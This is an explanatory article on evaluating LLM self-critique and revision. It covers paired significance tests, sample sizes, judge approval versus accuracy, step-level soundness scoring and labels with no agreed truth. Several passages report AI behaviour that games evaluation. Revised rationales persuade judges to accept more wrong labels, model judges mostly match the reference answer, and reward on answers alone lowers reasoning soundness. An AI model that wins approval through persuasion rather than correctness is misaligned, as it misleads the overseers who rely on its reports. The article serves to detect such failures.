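Wang uses exam scores to explain the value of pairing. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, the second student may have scored higher because last year's questions were easier. Giving both students the same exam rules out that explanation.

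The choice of test can change the conclusion. Suppose that, out of 1,000 labels, revision corrects 60 and introduces errors in 30, so accuracy rises from 80% to 83%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002. A test that treats the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of comments gives about 0.08, which might lead the developer to dismiss a real improvement.

Pairing also reduces the number of comments needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required sample. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% significance level. If *c* is the share of labels that revision repairs or breaks, and δ is the net gain in accuracy, the experiment needs about

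7.85 × (*c* − δ²) / δ²

comments. In the example, *c* is 0.09 and δ is 0.03, so about 780 comments are enough, compared with about 2,600 per arm without pairing. A net gain of one point with the same *c* would take about 7,100. On 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required sample by a factor of 2.15. Revision can benefit more, because most labels stay the same.

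McNemar's test can compare any two arms. The most useful comparison is self-critique against resampling, where a "repair" is a comment that only self-critique labels correctly. With several comparisons, one may look significant by chance. Holm's method corrects for this by testing the smallest of *m* p-values against 0.05/*m*, the next smallest against 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not significant. If the developer averages several runs per comment, a comment's score can fall between right and wrong, so a paired bootstrap, which resamples whole comments, can replace McNemar's test.

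McNemar's test measures only the balance between repairs and breaks. With 40 of each, the p-value is 1, just as it would be if revision had changed nothing. The developer therefore has to report the counts as well.

### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Suppose the model labels 800 of the 1,000 comments correctly, and revision repairs 40 labels and breaks 40. That is a repair rate of 20% and a break rate of 5%, which puts the model exactly at the break-even point. Suppose also that the revised rationales make judges readier to accept every label:

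| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 800 | 800 |
| Right labels accepted | 720 (90%) | 760 (95%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 80 (40%) | 120 (60%) |
| All labels accepted | 800 (80%) | 880 (88%) |
| Accepted labels that are right | 90% | 86.4% |

Approval rose by eight points, but the labels were no more accurate, and half of the 80 additional approvals went to wrong labels. A developer who measured only approval would miss this. Measuring the judges' accuracy would not reveal it either, because they gave the correct verdict on 840 labels both times. The 40 extra right labels they accepted offset the 40 extra wrong ones.

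How much harm this does depends on how the forum uses the verdicts. If moderators recheck every rejected label and correct the wrong ones, revision reduces the number of labels they recheck from 200 to 120 but raises the number of wrong labels that nobody catches from 80 to 120.

The totals mix correctness with persuasiveness, because some labels changed along with their rationales. To measure persuasiveness alone, the developer can compare acceptance before and after revision for the 760 labels that stayed right and the 160 that stayed wrong. These labels did not change, so higher acceptance must come from the rationale or from differences between judges, which random assignment evens out.

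Approval can also rise simply because a judge has more chances to approve. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes short explanations of why Netflix recommends a title. A model judge passes or rejects each explanation. After a rejection, the system receives the judge's reasons and tries again, up to three times. The share of explanations that had passed rose with every retry, and Kong and colleagues attribute the increase to the judge's comments.

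A cumulative pass rate can't fall with more retries, and it would rise even if the writer ignored the judge's comments. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 20% of bad explanations, and each retry produces another bad one. If the verdicts are independent, the judge will pass a bad explanation within four attempts in 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of cases. The comments may well help too, and a control arm that retries without seeing them would show how much of the increase they explain.

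Netflix checks the judge against people. Kong and colleagues measure how many bad explanations it rejects and how many good ones it passes, and they add about 300 newly rated explanations a week during tests. They also count how often the judge rejects a bad explanation for the same reason a human gave. If it correctly rejects an explanation but gives a mistaken reason, the writer is told to fix the wrong thing.

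### Scoring soundness step by step

A right label says little about the reasons given for it, especially when there are only two labels to choose from. In *DPrivBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether algorithms satisfied a stated privacy guarantee, yes or no. For the 125 research-level questions, another model, GPT-5.4, graded the reasoning behind the right answers with expert notes as a guide. It counted reasoning as plausible if it went in the right direction with fixable faults, and as sound if it had at most a minor gap. The figures are percentages:

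| Model | Right labels | Plausible, among right labels | Sound, among right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-High | 88.2 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.5 | 97.3 | 84.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.8 | 94.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.6 | 70.2 | 42.9 |

The top two models were almost equally accurate, but their soundness differed by 13 points. Always answering "no" would have scored 66.4%, so Gemini-2.5-Flash could be right fairly often without a good argument.

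A single grade for the whole rationale doesn't show where it fails, so researchers also score the steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had four annotators, working in pairs, check 2,044 steps in 437 chains of reasoning against the passages the model was given. A step passed if the passages stated it or it followed from them. The annotators agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). Of the chains with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The researchers had picked chains that model judges disagreed on, so the figure may differ for ordinary rationales.

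Many of these errors may not matter to the conclusion. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 contained an error in the reasoning. In 8, the model corrected the error or abandoned that line of thought. In 7, the error concerned a side remark, and in another 7 it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Only the other 2 lacked a valid argument for the answer. A developer should therefore count false statements separately from failures of the main argument, because otherwise deleting a wrong date from a rationale would count for as much as repairing its central claim.

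The opposite failure is a rationale in which every statement is true but the label doesn't follow. In an example from *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked which of two films has the director who was born first. It correctly found that the director of *Moonstruck* was born in 1926 and the director of *Please Give* in 1960, but then answered *Please Give*.

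Their scoring has three parts, each either 1 or 0. Local soundness, *L*, is 1 if the evidence and earlier steps support every substantive step. Alignment, *A*, is 1 if the reasoning addresses the question asked. Closure, *C*, is 1 if the stated steps establish the submitted answer. The reasoning is reliable only if *L* × *A* × *C* = 1. A rationale for the rose comment might state that the rule bans insults aimed at other members, that the comment contains "idiot", and that the writer pruned in July last year. All three steps are true, but they don't establish a breach, so *C* = 0.

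Of 2,598 responses, 313 failed on alignment or closure, and 145 of those had support for every step. When the researchers limited false alarms to 5% of reliable responses, programs that check claims against the evidence caught at most 11% of the 145. Separate model judges for alignment and closure each caught over 40%. A revision that only corrects facts could therefore leave these errors in place.

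The developer has to set the scoring rules before seeing any results. Pham and colleagues failed any step that the passages didn't support, while Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as false just because it lacked a proof. A revision that adds true but unsupported remarks would score lower under the first rule. It's also easier to agree that a rationale contains an error than to agree on where it is. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43% on the exact step.

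### Using models to score soundness

Scoring thousands of rationales by hand is expensive, so most developers will want a model to do some of it. That model should not see the reference label. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models with and without the correct answer. When the models saw it, the share of solutions with wrong answers that they flagged rose by 30 percentage points, but they got no better at flagging solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share flagged was 66 points lower than when those models saw the true answer. The reasoning in the solutions was identical, so much of the models' apparent checking of the argument was only a comparison with the answer they were given.

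Developers can measure a judge's error rates by planting errors. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step, and replaced one step in each with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow. Three models from 2025 judged only that step, with the earlier steps in view. They caught 83% to 95% of the replacements and wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of the original steps. When they read whole solutions, they wrongly flagged 40% to 55% of the unaltered solutions. The best judge at locating errors, o4-mini, named the exact step only 68% of the time.

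These rates allow a rough correction. If a judge flags a share *q* of all rationales, catches a share *s* of faulty ones and wrongly flags a share *e* of sound ones, the true share of faulty rationales is

(*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

o4-mini flagged 94% of faulty whole solutions (*s* = 0.94) and 40% of correct ones (*e* = 0.40). At those rates, if it flagged 60% of a set of rationales, about 36% of the set would be faulty. The developer should measure *s* and *e* separately for drafts and revisions, because polished wording might make the judge miss more errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the true *s* is lower.

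Judges are particularly bad at noticing what is missing. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the middle steps, and the judges still rated completeness at around 3 out of 4. A model that shortens and cleans up its rationale in response to a critique could remove necessary reasoning without lowering this score.

During training, a model's answers can become more accurate while its reasoning steps become less sound. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model only for its answers, its answers improved but the average soundness of its steps fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. Adding a reward for sound steps raised both. However, models from the same families as the soundness judges had labelled the training data for that reward, so some of the improvement may reflect the judges' preferences.

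### Labels with no agreed truth

The design depends on the hidden reference labels. Even answer keys for factual questions contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of 99 physics reference answers to be wrong or physically unsound. For moral and policy judgements, there may be no answer key.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons experts disagree about a label into unclear criteria, overlapping categories and legitimate differences of opinion. The paper studied a scheme for classifying sentences in sales documents by the main benefit they offer. Experts split the categories into nine yes-or-no criteria, and annotators applied each one separately. Most of the instability came from a few criteria. Nearly half of the sentences that matched any category matched more than one, so a single label for those sentences was bound to be partly arbitrary.

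The forum could do the same by asking moderators separately whether a comment is an insult and whether it is aimed at a member. If they agree on the first question but split on the second, the rule needs clearer wording, and revising rationales won't settle the label. As Rair and colleagues point out, an overall agreement score can't show which problem is responsible, and even a split vote on one criterion may reflect either an unclear boundary or a real difference of opinion.

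Whether expert agreement can stand in for correctness depends on what the labels are for. A forum's rule means what its moderators decide it means, so their settled ruling can serve as the reference label. Rair and colleagues call labelling that enforces one interpretation prescriptive. But ethicists who agree on whether a doctor may lie to spare a patient distress may share a mistake. If a revision moves labels towards their view, the developer should report increased agreement with experts, not increased correctness.

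Descriptive labelling records the spread of opinion. If six of ten moderators would allow a comment, changing its label from breach to allowed raises expected agreement from 40% to 60%, so counting the change as a full repair would exaggerate the improvement. A perspectivist approach also looks for coherent groups behind the disagreement, so the developer could report whether revision moves labels towards one group's view.

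A developer can test a rationale by using its principle to predict rulings on held-out cases. Suppose a revised rationale relies on the principle that insults to unnamed groups may stay up. The developer can apply that principle to 50 past comments that the model hasn't seen and compare the results with the moderators' rulings. If the revised principle predicts more of those rulings than the draft's principle did, it is closer to how the moderators decide. This test can't show that the moderators are right or that the principle will suit a new kind of dispute.

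Checking a model's consistency can expose errors without any reference labels. Suppose the developer changes an irrelevant detail in each comment, such as the name of the plant, and the model's yes-or-no label flips for 20% of the comments. If each comment has a correct label that the change doesn't affect, one label in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of the labels across both versions are wrong. The true error rate could be higher because consistent labels can also be wrong. A model that allows every comment is perfectly consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes.

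Persuasiveness is easier to measure than correctness here. The developer can have the model write and revise a rationale for each side of a disputed question, and show each judge one of them at random. If revision raises acceptance of both sides equally, it has made the arguments more persuasive without favouring either answer. If it helps one side more, that side may have better reasons, or the model may argue it better. The developer can still check the factual claims in each rationale, even when nobody can agree on the verdict.
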